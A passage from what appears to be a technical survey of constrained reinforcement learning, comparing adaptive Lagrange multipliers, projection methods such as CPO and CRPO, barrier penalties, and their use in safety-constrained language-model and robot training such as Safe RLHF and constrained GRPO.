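*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) introduces URSA, a method for real robots that comes closer to running the whole loop at once. URSA taught a four-legged robot different ways of walking. An encoder summarises the robot's posture, and a skill is a target for the average of that summary over time. The policy maximises forward movement under two constraints. It must stay within a distance δ of the requested skill, and its predicted future cost must not be positive. The cost depends on a set of safe states that the designers define by hand, such as being upright in the walking experiments.

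The encoder, the cost predictor and two multiplier networks all learn during training. The encoder learns from a collection of up to 4,096 varied examples, and the robot adds new ones only from safe states. The permitted distance δ grows as the collection spreads out. The multiplier networks take the current state and skill as input, so the balance can differ between a slow crawl and a fast trot.

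To keep training stable, Grillotti and colleagues restrict both multipliers to values between 0 and 1 and train the policy to increase

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)·V − λ₁(1 − λ₂)·(D − δ) − λ₂·C.

Here V is the predicted return, D is the distance from the requested skill and C is the predicted cost. A high λ₂ suppresses both other terms, so safety takes priority. The three weights always sum to 1, which keeps the policy's steps a normal size, as in Stooke and colleagues' rescaled gradient.

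After five hours of real-world data collection, the robot had learned a range of gaits. In simulation, its skills covered four times as wide a range of joint positions as those of two comparison methods. URSA also adapted to damage better than both methods in five of nine simulated tests. On the real robot, it was compared with only one method and adapted better in three of five tests. These results measure variety and performance, not how well the safety constraint worked.

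URSA does not test empowerment against general impact either. Grillotti and colleagues specified which states were unsafe, and they acknowledge that nothing in the reward directly encourages new skills. URSA does show that a learned skill space, a learned cost predictor and two adaptive penalties can train together on a physical robot. As a next step, the researchers suggest learning the safety boundary from data, which would add another learned component.

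### A separate multiplier for each state

A single multiplier applies the same weight in every state, which can make an agent too cautious in open space and too careless near hazards. A multiplier that depends on the state can apply a strong penalty near a hazard and almost none elsewhere. But Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that using a network to output the multipliers makes oscillation worse. Changing the network's output for one state also changes it for similar states, so an overshoot near a hazard spreads to safe areas nearby. When the policy starts to avoid a hazard, the network is also trained on fewer examples of it and may stop outputting the penalty that was keeping the agent away.

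A network with a single adjustable parameter, w, shows the problem. Suppose the multiplier is 2w in state A and w in state B, with w = 0.5, so the multipliers are 1 and 0.5. State A exceeds its limit by 0.4, and state B is exactly at its limit. If the multipliers were separate, the ordinary rule with a step size of 1 would raise A's to 1.4 and leave B's at 0.5. Applying the same rule to w, averaged over the two states, raises w to 0.9. A's multiplier then becomes 1.8 instead of 1.4, and B's becomes 0.9 instead of 0.5, even though B does not exceed its limit.

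The method proposed by Zhang and colleagues, ALaM, first calculates the multiplier that each state should have:

target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρ·F(x)),

where F(x) is the predicted future cost from state x and ρ is the strength of the update. It then trains the network to match these targets as closely as possible. In the two-state example, with ρ = 1 and F measured relative to the limit, the best fit has w = 0.66 and multipliers of 1.32 and 0.66. B's multiplier still rises when it should not, but by much less.

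ALaM also adds the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian, so a violation affects the policy immediately, before the multiplier has grown. The multiplier network updates once every 200 policy steps, which gives the policy time to adjust. If violations remain too large, the penalty coefficient ρ increases by 1 per cent at a time, up to a maximum of 5.

Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. It had the best overall balance of return and cost among the eight methods compared. An ordinary multiplier and an earlier multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control and an augmented Lagrangian with a single multiplier were steadier but often had lower returns. Replacing ALaM's target fitting with ordinary gradient updates increased oscillation, so the quadratic penalty alone was not enough to stabilize training.

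With the learned multipliers, the area of high penalty around each obstacle also grew as the robot moved faster, which makes sense because the robot needed more distance to brake. The earlier network instead gave almost every state a high penalty at high speed.

Zhang and colleagues set the constraint slightly looser than complete safety. They allowed a discounted future cost of up to 0.1 from each state, because a limit of zero could make the policy too cautious. With their discount factor of 0.99, a single unsafe step stays within this limit only if it is at least 230 steps away.

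ALaM's convergence proof assumes that the return is concave in the policy, that the future cost is convex in the policy, and that the networks represent the required functions exactly. Mutual information violates the concavity assumption in the vase example, where each increase in r adds more mutual information than the last. All eight tasks also had fixed definitions of reward and cost, so ALaM had to adapt to a changing policy but not to changes in what counted as influence or impact.

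## Changing the policy update instead of the penalty

A multiplier, whether it is a single number or a network's output, affects the policy only through a weighted sum of return and cost. Other methods compute the gradients of return and cost separately and determine at each update how to combine them. Most store no multiplier between updates, so they avoid the lag that makes an ordinary multiplier oscillate.

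### When the two gradients conflict

Let g_r be the direction in parameter space that raises return fastest, and g_c the direction that lowers cost fastest. The two conflict when their inner product is negative, meaning the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. A small step along g_r then raises both return and cost.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_c = (−0.6, 0.8). To first order, a step raises return by its inner product with g_r and lowers cost by its inner product with g_c. The inner product of g_r and g_c is −0.6, so a step of g_r raises return by 1 and cost by 0.6. A step of g_r + g_c = (0.4, 0.8) raises return by 0.4 and lowers cost by 0.4.

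A policy exactly at its limit has no need to lower its cost further. It can instead remove from g_r the part that opposes g_c:

g_r − (g_r·g_c / |g_c|²)·g_c = (1, 0) + 0.6·(−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48).

This step raises return by 0.64 and leaves cost unchanged to first order. A Lagrange multiplier of 0.6 would give the same step, so the projection in effect computes a multiplier from the current gradients instead of accumulating one from past violations.

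If the directions are exactly opposite, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the projection removes all of g_r and leaves no direction for a step. This happens at every policy on a smooth trade-off frontier, because otherwise some small step would raise return without raising cost. Projection alone would therefore stop at any point on the frontier, regardless of the limit. In the door example, where all influence gained counts as impact, the directions are opposite everywhere beyond the baseline, so projection alone would never move the agent.

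### Constrained policy optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced an algorithm, CPO, that solves a small constrained problem at every update:

maximise g_r·Δ subject to c − g_c·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Here Δ is the change in the policy's parameters, and c is the current violation, J_C − d. The matrix H measures how strongly each parameter change alters the policy's action probabilities. The last condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the first-order estimates to be reasonably accurate.

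In the two-parameter example, let the trust region be a circle of radius 0.1. The step depends on the current cost:

- Well below the limit, CPO steps to (0.1, 0), because the extra cost of 0.06 is still allowed.
- At the limit, it steps to (0.08, 0.06), which is the projected direction at the full permitted length.
- At 0.05 above the limit, it steps to about (0.04, 0.09). This is just enough to return to the limit, and the rest of the step raises return.
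- At more than 0.1 above the limit, no step within the region is enough. CPO takes a recovery step, (−0.06, 0.08), which lowers cost as fast as possible and ignores return.

With exact estimates, CPO would solve the two-action case in which an ordinary multiplier cycles forever. It would raise the probability of acting to 0.5 and stop there.

Real estimates contain errors, and the paper bounds the resulting violation. After an update from any policy for which the problem has a solution, the cost is at most

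d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, a measure of how much its actions add to predicted cost. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case.

The practical algorithm therefore has further safeguards. It shortens each step until it predicts from the sampled data that the new policy will comply with the constraint. In most of the experiments, the cost also included a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

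The experiments used simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. In the simpler tasks, CPO stayed almost exactly at the constraint limit. A baseline with an ordinary multiplier and the same trust region usually complied by the end, but often overshot or overcorrected during training. With a four-legged robot, the baseline roughly complied until the robot learned to run, at about update 350. Violations then spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the point-robot tasks but could substantially reduce return. The comparison predates PID multipliers, so it does not show that CPO does better than a well-damped penalty.

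*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) splits the update into two steps. It first takes a full step to raise return, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit. In the example, starting at the limit and using ordinary distance, the update is (0.1, 0) after the first step and (0.064, 0.048) after the second. This final update points in the same direction as CPO's step but is shorter.

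### When the recovery step blocks learning

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes a small problem in which CPO becomes safe but never learns the task. In an equivalent version, an agent earns a reward for entering a second room, where one action is safe and the other may break a vase. The cost limit is zero, so the best policy always enters and then chooses the safe action.

An untrained agent sometimes breaks the vase, so CPO starts with recovery steps, which only try to reduce the constraint violation. Entering the room less often reduces it, and Wagner and colleagues show that no update makes the agent enter more often. If the initial probability of entering is 0.2, the return can never exceed a fifth of the best achievable return. This is a mild form of the early collapse that heavy penalties can cause.

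Their alternative requires each update to achieve only a share β of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. The rest of the step can raise return. They prove that, for problems with finitely many states and exact updates, cost converges to its minimum. If β is below 1, return also converges to the best achievable at that cost.

The practical version mixes a pure return step with a pure cost step. With steps of length 1 in the two-parameter example, β = 0.25 gives the update (0.15, 0.425), which raises return by 0.15 and lowers cost by 0.25. But β = 0.5 gives (−0.1, 0.55), which lowers return. When the gradients conflict, the method doesn't guarantee that each update improves both return and cost. Wagner and colleagues report good safety and task performance in Safety-Gymnasium, though they aim only for a safe final policy and assume that violations during training do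 no harm.

### Switching between return and cost

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, use a simpler rule. CRPO, short for constraint-rectified policy optimization, repeats three operations:

1. Estimate the return and cost of the current policy.
2. If the estimated cost is at most d + η, where η is a small tolerance, record the policy as acceptable and take one step to raise return.
3. Otherwise, take one step to lower cost. If the policy violates several limits, choose any one of them.

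After T updates, the algorithm picks one of the acceptable policies at random. Xu and colleagues prove that the expected loss of return and the violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T. Every candidate roughly meets the limit, unlike in the classical mixtures discussed earlier, where some policies could be far above it. Only the return guarantee depends on averaging over the random choice.

The proof assumes natural policy gradient updates and accurate estimates of each action's value. It covers policies stored as tables and some two-layer networks. Using a network adds an error proportional to m^(−1/8), where m is the network's width, so halving that error would take a network 256 times as wide.

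Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part arm, each with two cost limits. Over ten seeds, CRPO kept the costs almost exactly at their limits. Training with an ordinary multiplier and a tuned step size also met the limits eventually, but it took longer, enforced them unevenly and earned less return. CRPO's results changed little over a wide range of tolerances.

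CRPO can still chatter, making small, rapid switches around the limit. Suppose the two-action agent has an impact limit of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, and each update changes its probability of acting by 0.03. Starting from 0.40, the probability rises to 0.52, then alternates between 0.49 and 0.52 forever. These swings are no larger than one update, whereas an ordinary multiplier can swing the agent between never acting and always acting. But if training stops at 0.52, the last iterate violates the limit.

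### Combining gradients near the limit

In *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) try to reduce this switching by placing a band around the cost limit. The algorithm only lowers cost when cost is above the band, and only raises return when cost is below it. Inside the band, it averages the gradients for return and cost. If the two gradients conflict, it first removes from each the part that opposes the other.

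The table compares the methods for a policy at its limit in the two-parameter example, with a maximum step length of 1.

| Update | Step | Change in return | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.2, 0.4) | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Gu and colleagues | (0.32, 0.64) | +0.32 | −0.32 |
| CRPO, averaged over many updates | (0.4, 0.3) | +0.4 | 0 |
| Projected return direction | (0.64, 0.48) | +0.64 | 0 |
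| CPO | (0.8, 0.6) | +0.8 | 0 |

CRPO makes slower progress than CPO because some of its steps undo the cost increases caused by others. When the two gradients are equally long, Gu and colleagues' step points in the same direction as the gradients' plain average but is 1.6 times as long. They cite the extra length as an advantage, but a larger learning rate would have the same effect in that case.

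The projection matters more when the gradients differ in length. If g_r were (3, 0), the plain average would raise cost by 0.4, while the projected version would still lower it by 0.32.

The method achieved higher return and better safety than CRPO on two simulated tasks, making a robot walk and a humanoid stand up. In both, Gu and colleagues began enforcing safety only after 640,000 steps to encourage exploration. They also compared the method with three others, including an ordinary multiplier, on tasks with speed limits. With a one-legged hopper, their method earned the highest return while meeting the limit. With a four-legged robot, it met the limit at a return comparable to the others. The ordinary multiplier failed to meet the limit in either task.

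The method has no multiplier step size to tune, but a designer has to choose the band. The band ran from 35 to 45 for the walker, whose limit was 40, and from 16 to 25 for the hopper, whose limit was 25. A fixed band may let the cost settle at one of its edges, so some versions shrink the band during training.

Gu and colleagues prove that each update improves performance if the angle between the gradients is below 180 degrees. However, they define performance as return minus cost with equal weights, which is different from the best return within a cost limit. The proof also excludes an angle of exactly 180 degrees, which occurs at every policy on a smooth frontier.

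### Scaling the correction to the slope

A correction can also overshoot if it ignores how steeply cost changes with the policy. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) keeps an ordinary multiplier but adds a second correction whenever the cost exceeds the limit. If the violation is g and the cost gradient has length G, the shortest step back to the limit has length about g/G. The second correction covers a fraction α of that distance, before the learning rate is applied.

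For a violation of 10 and α = 0.5, the correction has length 2.5 where G = 2, and 0.25 where G = 20. Each would halve the violation. The quadratic penalty in the augmented Lagrangian instead makes a longer correction as G increases, because its correction has length c·g·G. With c = 0.1, the length is 2 where G = 2 and 20 where G = 20, and a full step in the second case would overshoot by a wide margin.

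The correction disappears once the policy meets the limit, so it doesn't change the solutions of the original problem. Belouadah and colleagues report that their method recovers from violations faster than existing methods and achieves higher return within the limit. But dividing by a small, noisy gradient can produce a huge correction, so their implementation smooths and caps the scaling factor.

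### Penalties that start before the limit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, argue that ordinary multipliers react only after a violation. This is true while the multiplier is still zero, but a positive multiplier continues to discourage cost when the policy is below the limit. Their method replaces the multiplier with a barrier, a penalty that grows as the cost approaches the limit. If g = J_C − d, the penalty is

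−(1/τ)·log(−g) for g ≤ −1/τ², and a straight line of slope τ above that point.

The barrier's slope acts as the penalty weight. With the default of τ = 20, the weight is 0.01 when the cost is 5 below the limit, 0.05 when it is 1 below, and 20 when it reaches the limit. On the illustrative frontier 4√c with a limit of 25, the best policy under this penalty has a cost of about 24.9 and gives up about 0.05 of return. This agrees with the theoretical bound of 1/τ = 0.05 on the loss from one barrier.

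Yang and colleagues also add a bonus for exploring near the limit. The table compares the full method with an ordinary multiplier on four speed-limit tasks. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals over six seeds.

| Task (cost limit) | Return, barrier | Cost, barrier | Return, multiplier | Cost, multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,342 ± 59 | 240 ± 3 | 1,307 ± 164 | 260 ± 40 |
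| Walker2D (333) | 3,573 ± 272 | 313 ± 18 | 2,786 ± 543 | 296 ± 61 |
| Ant (465) | 3,752 ± 228 | 448 ± 9 | 3,444 ± 375 | 467 ± 110 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,747 ± 167 | 432 ± 16 | 3,303 ± 1,634 | 515 ± 294 |

The barrier method kept the average cost below the limit in all four tasks, and its costs varied much less between runs. But Yang and colleagues found that the best bonus size varied between tasks and seeds, and they tuned it separately for each setting. They also did not compare the method with a PID multiplier.

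The claim that the method provably causes fewer violations is weak, because the proof compares lower bounds on how much each method improves its objective. A method with a higher lower bound can still perform worse.

### A weight set by gradient agreement

*Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (Rho, Garg and colleagues, 2025) trains a four-legged robot with a task reward for moving forward and a diversity reward for developing distinct skills. In the main version, the diversity reward comes from METRA and is given for progress in a chosen direction. The policy maximises the task reward plus λ times the diversity reward. The method uses the inner product of two gradients to adjust λ, with the sole aim of increasing the task reward.

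A small increase in λ moves the next policy further along the diversity gradient. This improves task performance if the diversity and task gradients point in similar directions and reduces it if they point in opposing directions. The algorithm therefore raises λ when the inner product of the two gradients is positive and lowers λ when it is negative.

In a simulated task of leaping across 48-centimetre gaps, this rule learned faster and performed better than fixed weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, with three seeds each. Its weight started at 10 and gradually fell. The share of randomly chosen skills that succeeded rose from 43 to 97 per cent as the skills converged on similar behaviour. Rho and colleagues found that a single value network made training unstable, so they used separate networks for the two terms, as Stooke and colleagues did.

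This experiment combines something close to an influence objective with a task reward, but it has no impact constraint. Applying the same rule to an impact penalty would be a mistake, because the penalty's weight would fall whenever limiting impact conflicted with the capability objective, which is when the constraint is needed.

### Computing time and noise

CPO's update uses the matrix H, which has 100 million entries for a network with 10,000 parameters. CPO uses an iterative approximation to avoid inverting H directly, but this still adds computation to each update. Belouadah and colleagues note that simpler methods have matched or beaten such algorithms on standard benchmarks. CRPO needs only one policy gradient per update, and Gu and colleagues' projection needs two gradients and their inner product, though both can also use trust-region steps, which require more computation.

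Noise can make a switching method choose the wrong step. Suppose the limit is 25, the tolerance is 0.5 and the cost estimate typically has an error of 16, as in the earlier example of averaging over ten episodes. If the errors are normally distributed, CRPO would take a step to raise return about one time in six when the true cost was 41. At a true cost of 17, it would take an unnecessary step to reduce cost about three times in ten. The barrier is also sensitive to noise, because its weight rises from 0.05 to 20 over the last unit of cost below the limit.

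Noise can also bias a projection, even when the gradient estimates are unbiased. Suppose g_r is (1, 0), and the estimate of g_c is equally likely to be (−0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, 0.8). The average estimate, (0, 0.8), does not conflict with g_r, and a plain average of the two gradients would be (0.5, 0.4). Gu and colleagues' rule projects only when the estimates conflict, so its average step is (0.56, 0.52), which puts more emphasis on cost than the plain average does. Averaging over more updates would not remove this bias. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that noise can prevent gradient manipulation from converging to the best solution, and they propose estimating values more accurately.

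The problem is worse when the true gradients are exactly opposite. Suppose noise turns (1, 0) and (−1, 0) into (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.1). Projection leaves a step of length 0.3 that is entirely noise. CPO would extend that step to the edge of its trust region, so it could keep moving in random directions even at the right solution. An agent whose influence counted in full as impact would face this problem whenever it was at its impact limit, throughout training. This is an inference from the update rules, and no published experiment has tested it.

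## Adaptive penalties in the training of large models

Developers also use Lagrange multipliers to train language models to be helpful under a limit on harm, and robot models to finish tasks under a limit on collisions. These limits concern harmful output or unsafe motion, not general impact on the world. The model itself is the policy. For a language model, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. Collapse to inaction means refusing every request, which avoids harm but makes the model useless.

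### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on predicted human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

If a single score covers both helpfulness and safety, the balance depends on how each annotator weighed the two. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore separated them in *Safe RLHF*. Annotators ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model was trained to give harmful responses a cost above zero and harmless ones a cost below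 zero.

The language model then maximises its expected reward subject to J_C = E[C] + d ≤ 0, where d is a safety margin. Dai and colleagues wanted to apply the limit to every response but used the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. Since costs can be negative, very safe responses can offset a few harmful ones.

The multiplier follows the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·J_C.

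Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes λ slow to change when it is small. When steps are small, each update lowers 1/λ by about α·J_C. With α = 0.04 and a steady violation of 1, λ takes about 25 updates to rise from 0.5 to 1, but about 225 to rise from 0.1 to 1. A long period of safe behaviour could therefore leave the penalty slow to respond to a new violation.

As in the PID method, the algorithm divides the policy's loss by 1 + λ. It also penalises the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how much the response probabilities have changed. Half of this penalty goes into the reward and half into the cost, so its weight does not depend on λ. Like an entropy bonus, the KL penalty adds curvature, which helps damp oscillation.

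Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. However, each round used new preference data, and the second and third added prompts from attacks on the model, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the multiplier.

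A comparison with seven fixed weights better isolates the effect of the adaptive multiplier. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two qualities better, but the improvements were smaller than with the adaptive multiplier. A finer grid of weights might have narrowed the gap.

Dai and colleagues plotted the multiplier and a moving average of the cost for the first round, and reported that the multiplier was smaller when the model met the limit. They did not report the size of any swings, and a moving average would hide rapid ones. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) later applied the same logarithmic rule to models that process images as well as text.

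### Capping a reward model

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so beyond a certain score, further gains can make responses worse, for instance by making them wordy. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this score the proxy point and use multipliers to stop training from going past it.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The evaluation score, an average of other text-quality metrics, stood in for human ratings. To find the proxy points, the researchers trained the model on each reward alone and recorded the reward value at which the evaluation score peaked. Because the rewards were correlated, the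 best pair of values differed from the two values found separately.

The most successful version kept the model as close as possible to the original while holding each reward at its proxy point. Its multipliers could be negative, so training could push a reward back down if it overshot. Over five seeds, this version had the highest final evaluation score, and setting the targets 10 per cent higher or lower made it perform worse.

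Another version maximised a weighted sum of the rewards while capping each one, so the objective and the limits applied to the same quantities, much as they would if all influence counted as impact. It did worse than the other constrained versions, and Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to greater instability. The model was small and the capped quantities were measures of text quality, so the result is only weak evidence that training is harder when an objective and a constraint directly oppose each other.

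They also kept the multipliers within a fixed range and used little momentum. More momentum could keep the multipliers high for too long after the model met its constraints. This agrees with the finding that momentum acts as a negative proportional gain. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reused the method as a baseline with a single learned reward model, taking the most conservative proxy point from several runs.

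### Why normalising a combined reward distorts the trade-off

Safe RLHF uses PPO, which needs an extra network to predict future reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability.

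The obvious way to add a constraint is to compute a combined score, S = λ_R·R − λ_C·C, and normalise that. Here R is the reward, C is the cost, and the weights λ_R and λ_C add up to 1. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this changes the weights. If reward and cost are each measured in standard deviations, the effective weight on cost is

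λ_C·σ_C / σ_S,

where σ_C and σ_S are the standard deviations of the cost and the combined score within the group. The effective weight therefore varies between groups. Since σ_S depends on all the multipliers, changing one of them also changes the effective weight of everything else.

Suppose a robot makes eight attempts at each of two tasks, with λ_R = 0.95 and λ_C = 0.05. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and touching lava incurs a penalty of 1.

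| Group of eight attempts | Size of advantages, combined before normalising | Size of advantages, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|
| Four reach the goal, none touches lava | 1 | 0.95 |
| None reaches the goal, four touch lava | 1 | 0.05 |

In the second group, only the cost varies, so dividing by the standard deviation scales it to unit variance however small λ_C is. A penalty meant to have one nineteenth of the reward's weight then has as much influence as the reward. This would matter most early in training, when few attempts succeed.

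Girgis and colleagues instead normalise reward and cost separately and then combine them:

A = λ_R·(R − R̄)/σ_R − λ_C·(C − C̄)/σ_C,

where R̄ and C̄ are the group averages. The multipliers now set the weights directly.

Normalising reward and cost separately means that the update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. If only one attempt in eight touches lava, its cost is 2.6 standard deviations above the average, but if four do, each is only 1 above, so a violation counts for more when it is rare. Normalising the combined score keeps the intended exchange rate between reward and cost within a single group, but normalising them separately does not. The multiplier then no longer gives the slope of the trade-off frontier, which also happens when PID training rescales the gradients.

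Girgis and colleagues first compared the two versions in a gridworld with lava and a battery that runs down, using five seeds and a 1 per cent limit on each kind of violation. With combined scores, violations fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. With separate normalisation, violations rose toward their limits, and learning varied less between seeds. In a test with fixed weights, a lava weight of only 0.01 reduced lava contact almost to its minimum when the scores were combined first.

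### Driving and arithmetic

The second test used a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from images. The constraints required it to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and follow the correct direction of travel in 99 per cent of scenes. On difficult test scenes, the overall driving score was 0.774 with separate normalisation and 0.743 with combined scores. The model had started at 0.651, and four versions with fixed weights all finished below that. PPO with multipliers scored 0.737, but on a harder set of synthetic scenes it scored 0.536, slightly better than the 0.516 with separate normalisation.

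The multipliers show why the two versions differed. With combined scores, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, yet the model still missed the target and kept making faster progress along the route. With separate normalisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. At around step 2,500, the model began to cause more collisions, and the collision multiplier rose sharply while the drivable-area multiplier fell. Girgis and colleagues describe this as a useful shift of emphasis between constraints. A single shift is not evidence of sustained oscillation.

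The third test reversed the usual roles by making brevity the objective and correctness a constraint. Models of three sizes solved school arithmetic problems, with further constraints on answer format.

| Model size (parameters) | Correctness target | Combined scores | Separate normalisation | PPO with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
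| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

With combined scores, the largest model's answers were shorter but less often correct, averaging 120 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 257 with separate normalisation. The models met their targets on the training problems, but every result in the table, which covers new problems, is below its target.

Girgis and colleagues also warn that one unattainable constraint can stall progress on all the others. The weights add up to 1, so the multiplier for that constraint can take almost all of the weight.

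### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* (June 2026) applies separate normalisation to training a robot arm. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It trains inside a second model that predicts video of the results of its movements, so collisions during this stage damage nothing. One network scores task progress in the predicted video, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The constraint sets a limit of 0.2 on the average of the 16 highest collision probabilities in an attempt.

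The developers compared the system with six others on simulated tasks. Level I tasks have obstacles near the target object, and Level II tasks have them along the arm's path. All training used Level I tasks. Safe success means finishing the task without a collision.

| Method | Level I task success | Level I safe success | Share of Level I successes with a collision | Level II safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
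| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% | 49.6% |
| SafeVLA (safety constraint, no video model) | 54.3% | 45.0% | 17% | 49.5% |
| WMPO (video model, no constraint) | 60.6% | 44.9% | 26% | 46.1% |
| WoVR (video model, no constraint) | 50.6% | 37.6% | 26% | 44.0% |
| PPO (task reward only) | 54.1% | 39.9% | 26% | 43.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (trained on safe demonstrations) | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% | 43.4% |
| AEGIS (filter on unsafe actions) | 32.4% | 28.5% | 12% | 30.5% |

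The two systems trained under a constraint had fewer collisions among their successes than the systems trained without one. But SafeDojo led SafeVLA on Level I because it finished more tasks; the same share of both systems' successes involved a collision. On Level II, the two were nearly tied. SafeDojo also had the best average results on five tasks with real robots, completing 76 per cent of attempts overall and 70 per cent safely, in a modest number of trials.

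The evidence for the adaptive multiplier itself is weaker. In a test on one task, turning off its updates raised task success from 60 to 68 per cent and lowered safe success only from 48 to 46 per cent. The multiplier's starting value had a much larger effect on safe success, which was 38 per cent with a starting value of 0.1, 58 per cent with 0.2, 48 per cent with 0.3 and 26 per cent with 0.6.

The developers report that training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates. With a multiplier step size of 0.05 and a cost limit of 0.2, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.01 per update, so going from 0.6 to 0.2 takes at least 40 updates. At the checkpoint they selected, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit. At a saddle point, the multiplier would be zero when the cost is this far below the limit, so it had either reached zero or was still falling. In such a short run, an adaptive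 penalty behaves much like a fixed one, and developers still have to choose its starting value well.

### Oscillation in language-model training

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, study oscillation directly. They use optimistic updates for both the policy and the multiplier, and prove that the last iterate's distance from the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per update. The proof relies on the KL penalty and on exact policy updates. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a region around the solution, whose size depends on the errors in the updates.

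One small example has two responses, one of which earns a reward of 1 but may appear at most 30 per cent of the time. The reference model already uses it 30 per cent of the time, so the best policy is to leave the model unchanged. Ordinary updates still oscillated without settling, while optimistic updates converged.

The step sizes explain much of this. In a linear approximation near the solution, each simultaneous update with the stated step size of 0.6 for both policy and multiplier increases their distance from the solution by about 2 per cent. The KL penalty provides some damping, but too little for such a large multiplier step size. By the same approximation, the ordinary method would also converge with a multiplier step size below about 0.24.

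Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They chose settings to destabilise the ordinary method. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, more than ten times the largest value Dai and colleagues used, and the policy's learning rate was about five times theirs. The ordinary method ended with worse safety, while the optimistic one met the limit and kept a competitive reward.

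In this experiment, the policy used standard PPO, and only the multiplier's update was optimistic. This makes the method closer to proportional-integral control than to the algorithm in the proof. Li and colleagues plotted reward and constraint values, but did not plot the multiplier or report the size of its swings. Their experiment shows that aggressive settings can destabilise a large model's training, but not how often this happens at ordinary settings.

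### Bounding, fixing or precomputing the weight

Some developers cap the multiplier to prevent runaway growth. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps it between zero and a chosen maximum in a language-model safety experiment. However, if enforcing the constraint requires a penalty larger than the maximum, the model will keep violating the constraint.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues against tuning a multiplier. It applies a fixed weight only to the cost above the limit, so the weight does not have to be exact.

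Other training methods still use a fixed penalty. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model with GRPO on a reward minus two weighted costs, and justifies this as equivalent to the policy's half of the Lagrangian problem. That is correct for a given pair of weights, but it leaves out the other half, finding weights that meet the limits. Ramirez and colleagues describe a fixed penalty as a multiplier with a step size of zero. The method also combines the terms before GRPO normalises them, which exposes it to the distortion that Girgis and colleagues identified.

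The KL penalty makes it possible to find the multiplier before training the language model. If β is the strength of the KL penalty and π_ref is the reference model, the best policy for a given λ is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·exp((r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y))/β),

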